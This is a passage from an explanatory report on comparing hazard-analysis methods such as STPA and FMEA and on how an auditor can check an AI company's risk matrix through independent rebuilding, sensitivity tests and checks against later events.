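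| Sulaman and colleagues | One per method | Car collision avoidance | FMEA 21 hazards, STPA 22 | 11 or 13, depending on the count | About the same, by estimate |
| Hassall and colleagues | 8 or 9 per workshop | Driverless trucks, automated coal cutting, a remotely controlled coal plant | Similar information from each method | Not counted | About 75 minutes per method |

The student experiment is only weak evidence for STPA. Groups took longer with STPA but still reported slightly more requirements per minute than with FMEA. Each method's result comes from only three group reports, though, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. The experiment's "recall" is also weaker than the usual measure, because it is a share of all the requirements the students reported, right or wrong, rather than of all the correct ones. The three methods' shares add up to 100%, so either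 no two methods produced the same requirement or shared requirements were counted more than once.

In the car study, the number of hazards that only STPA found depends on how the two lists are matched. The published diagram has 13 shared hazards, nine that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found. But the detailed comparison pairs 11 STPA hazards with 13 FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA ones. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods give similar results, though STPA described the causes in more detail. Companies may find it more useful to know that each method missed more than a third of the hazards the other found.

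The mining participants rated all four methods similarly for effectiveness, between 3.7 and 4.0 out of 5. STPA always came last in the day, when people may have been tired or may have already thought of the main risks. Hassall and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough and suggest combining parts of several, for example by starting with a diagram of how people and machines interact.

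Studies that favour STPA more strongly often involve people with a stake in it. Sulaman and colleagues describe a comparison on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, where STPA found every cause in the original fault-tree analysis, plus others involving software and design. In an analysis of a new air traffic procedure, STPA produced 19 safety requirements missing from both official documents. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA's developers carried out or contributed to earlier comparisons. None of these studies tested whether a method found feedback loops, and none concerned an AI company.

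### Why a longer list may not be more accurate

Counts from different methods often measure different things. Hindmarsh and colleagues include a 2016 study led by Pawlicki that applied FMEA and STPA to radiosurgery. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios. STPA therefore found 37% fewer problems than FMEA if one counts unsafe control actions, but more than three times as many if one counts scenarios.

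Even when the units match, a list could be long because the analysts split one hazard into five or included hazards that could never happen. To measure accuracy, someone has to know which hazards are real and count the ones the analysts missed and the false alarms. This is difficult because a hazard can be real without having caused any harm yet. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon asked experts to look at the apparent false alarms in one such test and found that some might be credible risks.

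Counts are even less informative when a language model does the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports that the thoroughness of STPA by models from five vendors varied more than threefold. In one run, a model analysed the hazard-analysis tool itself. All 156 unsafe control actions it recorded had a hazard and a safety requirement attached, because the software creates a slot for every combination and derives a requirement from each one that applies. The model marked none of the 156 as "not applicable", a label the human analyst in the car study used for many of the combinations. A perfect completeness score may therefore mean only that the model filled in every slot.

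### Checks for a reviewer

Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model their own risks and that independent experts audit the results. An auditor with the register and the matrix could make four checks in a few days.

The most revealing check is probably to have a second team build the matrix without seeing the original. Suppose the first team marks ten of the 30 cells, the second marks nine, and six of the links are the same. The teams agree on 23 cells, or 77%, but 17 of those are empty. They agree on fewer than half of the 13 links that either team marked. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many links both teams missed. The second team found six of the first team's ten links, so if it finds about 60% of all links, the total is about nine divided by 0.6, or 15. Teams from the same company may have the same blind spots, in which case the true total is higher.

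After comparing the matrices, the teams should pool them and investigate the links that only one team marked. Dallat and Salmon found that individuals performed poorly, but combining their analyses made the results significantly more valid. Switching to another method may not help as much. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) reports that the completeness of an STPA depends on the participants' expertise and imagination, a criticism also made of other methods. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared three methods for analysing accidents after the fact in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, and found no meaningful differences in how consistently analysts repeated their own results.

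The auditor should also remove each weakly supported link in turn and see whether the company's priorities change. In the nine-link example, restricting access to the strongest model was the best way to reduce misuse. If G→M doesn't exist, restricting access achieves nothing. Hiring enough reviewers to keep up with automated research and halving every rise in capability gain would then work about equally well, each reducing the rise in misuse from 0.7% to 0.3%. Removing the link from oversight to breaches (O→S), which is just as weakly supported, leaves restricting access as the best option. The company should therefore look for evidence on G→M before it spends much money on restricting access.

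Double counting can occur in the scores as well as in the links. Suppose the company had 120 cases of misuse last year, 20 of which happened because overworked reviewers missed a flaw. If the person responsible for the misuse score enters 120 as the starting level and the analyst then adds the effect of weak oversight, those 20 cases count twice. The auditor should ask whether each score already includes the effects of other hazards. One way to exclude those effects is to use Fang and Marle's "spontaneous" probabilities, which leave out any risk triggered by another.

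Finally, the auditor can compare the analysis with what happened later. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests testing a method by comparing the causes it identified with the hazards people report over a system's lifetime. This takes a long time for rare events. The fault trees for the G–R loop gave yearly probabilities of 9.75% or 52.5% for automated research exceeding the plan, depending on how the analyst handled the loop. The chance of three years without such an event would be 74% if the lower figure were right and 11% if the higher one were. Three such years would favour the lower figure but not prove it, and by then the company would have changed too much for either figure to apply.

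Individual links are quicker to test. G→R implies that staff will delegate more work within weeks of getting a better model, and the company can check this several times a year. It should write down each expected change and its timing beforehand, then count both the changes that happened and those that didn't. After an incident, the auditor can check whether the path that led to it was in the matrix.

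### When everything seems linked to everything

Critics of this kind of analysis often object, largely correctly, that every hazard affects every other in some way, so an accurate diagram would be full of arrows. But most of those arrows wouldn't affect what the company does. An analyst can leave out a link if nobody can describe both its mechanism and what would refute it, or if even at its strongest plausible weight it wouldn't change an action, an owner or a review trigger. Listing the omitted links, with a reason for each, lets later reviewers challenge those decisions.

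For example, skipping human review may speed up automated research (O→R). Suppose the strongest plausible weight for this link is 0.3. When the link is added to the nine-link example, misuse rises by 6.6% instead of 6.1%, but restricting access is still the best way to reduce it, followed by slowing capability gain. The company can leave the link out when choosing how to reduce misuse, but not when deciding which hazards to estimate together.

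Testing omitted links one at a time can miss small effects that add up. If each of the other 21 possible links had a weight of 0.05, a tenth of the weight of G→R, misuse would rise by 10.2% instead of 6.1%. Restricting access would still be the best option, but its advantage over slowing capability gain would be much smaller. Misuse would rise by 3.0% with restricted access and 3.9% with the slowdown, compared with 0.7% and 2.6% before. The analyst should therefore put all the omitted links back at once as a final test. If the same action still comes first, the company can use the simpler diagram to choose an action, but it should treat the diagram's estimate of the total risk as too low.
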